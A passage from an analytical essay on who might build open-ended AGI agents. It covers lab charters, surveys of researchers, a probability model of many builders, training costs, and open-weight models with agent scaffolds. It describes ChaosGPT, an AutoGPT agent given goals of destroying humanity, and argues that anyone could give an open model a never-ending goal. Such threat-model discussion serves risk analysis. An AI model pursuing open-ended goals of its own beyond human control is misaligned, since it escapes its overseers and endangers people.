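OpenAI also promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Typically, this would apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is hard to explain by profit alone. It suggests that the founders cared about AGI arriving safely, whoever built it, although OpenAI has not had to give anything up to keep it so far.

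Ideology and profit are hard to separate in practice, because the same statement can be both a sincere belief and an advertisement. According to The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, OpenAI's April 2026 principles cite its belief in universal prosperity to justify buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes claims that AGI is near as central to AI companies' sales pitch to investors.

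Surveys of AGI projects have the same problem. Baum found 45 projects in 2017. The academic ones tended to list advancing knowledge as their goal, and the corporate ones tended to list benefiting humanity. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum counted 72 projects in 37 countries in their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Most of the corporate projects did not list profit as a goal, though many presumably seek it.

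Researchers have rarely been asked directly about their motives, and the evidence is limited. *Optimists at Heart* (2022) reports a survey sent to 114 authors who work on AI for games. Of these, 27 replied, and the paper describes their answers as anecdotal. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran a larger survey, but it covered priorities rather than motives. Of 475 respondents, 77 per cent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23 per cent chose AGI.

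Even people who want AGI soon may not want an AGI agent in Drexler's sense. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted. Those who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to think future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Most of them don't seem to be trying to build an open-ended agent, though they might build one by mistake.

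### One group is enough

A minority can still matter a great deal, because it takes only one group to build an AGI agent. Suppose that *n* groups are able to build one and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each group has a 1 per cent chance, this comes to about 39 per cent a year with 50 groups and about 5 per cent with five.

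| Each group's yearly chance | 5 groups, one year | 50 groups, one year | 50 groups, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

The lower row shows the effect of weak practical incentives. If good services made AGI agents less attractive, and each group became ten times less likely to build one, the yearly risk from 50 groups would fall from 39 per cent to 5. Over ten years, however, the cumulative risk would reach 39 per cent. Weak incentives would delay the risk, and a government would have to use that time to reduce the number of groups or stop them from trying.

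Assuming that the groups are independent probably overstates the risk. They read the same papers, buy chips from the same few suppliers and may all lack the same idea. Suppose the missing idea has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a given year, and each group then has a 10 per cent chance of using it to build an agent that year. Each group's overall chance is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds is only about 10 per cent.

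The groups also differ in how much danger they see. Field asked people how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. So the group that goes ahead will probably be among the least worried, whether or not its confidence is justified.

OpenAI's leaders made a version of the many-actors argument in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In a passage quoted in Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*, they wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year while the number of builders grows. They concluded that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They may be right, but OpenAI wants to build superintelligence, so it has an interest in believing that nobody can prevent it.

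### Who would pay?

Few groups may be able to build an AGI agent because training the best models costs so much. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027.

The companies' total spending is far higher. In February 2026 Amazon and Alphabet forecast combined capital spending of about $380 billion for the year, much of it on AI. Aguirre puts the cost of the whole Apollo programme at about $250 billion in 2020 dollars.

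Aguirre says that curiosity drove most AI research until about 2020, but that large companies have since taken over and researchers "are no longer in charge of the process". If researchers need investors or governments to fund AGI agents, what the funders want matters more than what the researchers want. Investors want profit and governments want security and growth, so the question again depends on whether services can satisfy economic and military incentives, as Drexler thinks they can. On this view, Drexler conceded too much, because the people who want to build AGI agents out of curiosity can't pay for them.

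But some of the people who dream of building AGI also control money that could fund it. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be a smaller risk than being too late to superintelligence. He may expect the spending to be profitable, but other shareholders couldn't outvote him even if he didn't.

Outside investors also fund projects long before there are customers. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. Its investors presumably wanted a return, but their money let the founders pursue a single ambition without first showing that anyone would pay for the result.

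The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability also falls over time. In another study, Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that cost $400 million to train in 2026 would cost about $2.2 million five years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

Automated research could lower the barrier further. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI systems doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years. Automated AI research is the central service in Drexler's model, and it would let a group with few experts attempt work that now takes hundreds. The group would still have to pay for chips. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that staff account for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing several leading models, so removing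 every salary would cut the cost by half at most.

### Open models and cheap scaffolds

A group can avoid most of the training cost by starting with a model someone else has trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. The figures below come from different accounting methods, but the gaps between them are large enough to be informative.

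| Step | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Train one of the largest models of 2026 | At least $400 million, on Epoch AI's trend |
| Final training run for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024 | $5.6 million, without the earlier research |
| Further training that turned it into the reasoning model R1 | $294,000 |
| Run an open model for a year on eight rented processors at $3 an hour each | $210,000 |

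A programmer turns a model into an agent by adding a *scaffold*, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and memory. In early 2025, Aguirre gave a 90 per cent chance that combining existing models with known techniques of this kind would produce human-level agency. He was less sure about self-direction, in which a system develops and pursues its own goals. He gave a 45 per cent chance that known techniques would be enough for that, 40 per cent that larger models would be, and 15 per cent that it would take something new.

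An open-ended goal is the easiest part of an AI agent to add. Chan and colleagues describe AutoGPT, a 2023 scaffold that could chain together any number of calls to GPT-4 to carry out a high-level task. Within weeks of its release, somebody used it to create ChaosGPT, whose assigned goals included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT searched the web for information on nuclear weapons, posted on Twitter and achieved nothing. It was probably a joke, but somebody made it without any demand from a company or army.

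Scaffolds have improved since then. OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026, keeps a memory between conversations and can run at regular intervals without a new request. People mostly used it for chores such as handling email, but its memory and its ability to run unprompted are two things an open-ended agent needs, and a user can write the goal in a sentence.

Cheap scaffolds and open models therefore make it affordable to build a weak AGI agent, or something close to one, but not an agent more capable than everything around it. Drexler's hope that security services could contain AGI agents depends on this limit. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by about three months on average. A three-month lead could give defenders time to find and repair many software flaws before an attacker's agent found them, but not to build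 new vaccine factories.

### Can the builders hold back?

The largest companies have recently shown some restraint. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. In September, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

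These pauses show that ambitious people can wait when they think the danger is serious enough. But a short delay is much easier than giving up an ambition, and OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. The limits it proposed would also be based on a system's capability, regardless of whether the system's goal has an end. They might stop a laboratory from training a superintelligence, but a hobbyist could still give an existing open model a goal that never ends.

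Active prevention has the best chance of working before a developer publishes a model's parameters. Few groups can train a leading model, and most of them depend on investors, chip suppliers and governments that could make them stop. Once the parameters are public, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't take them back.
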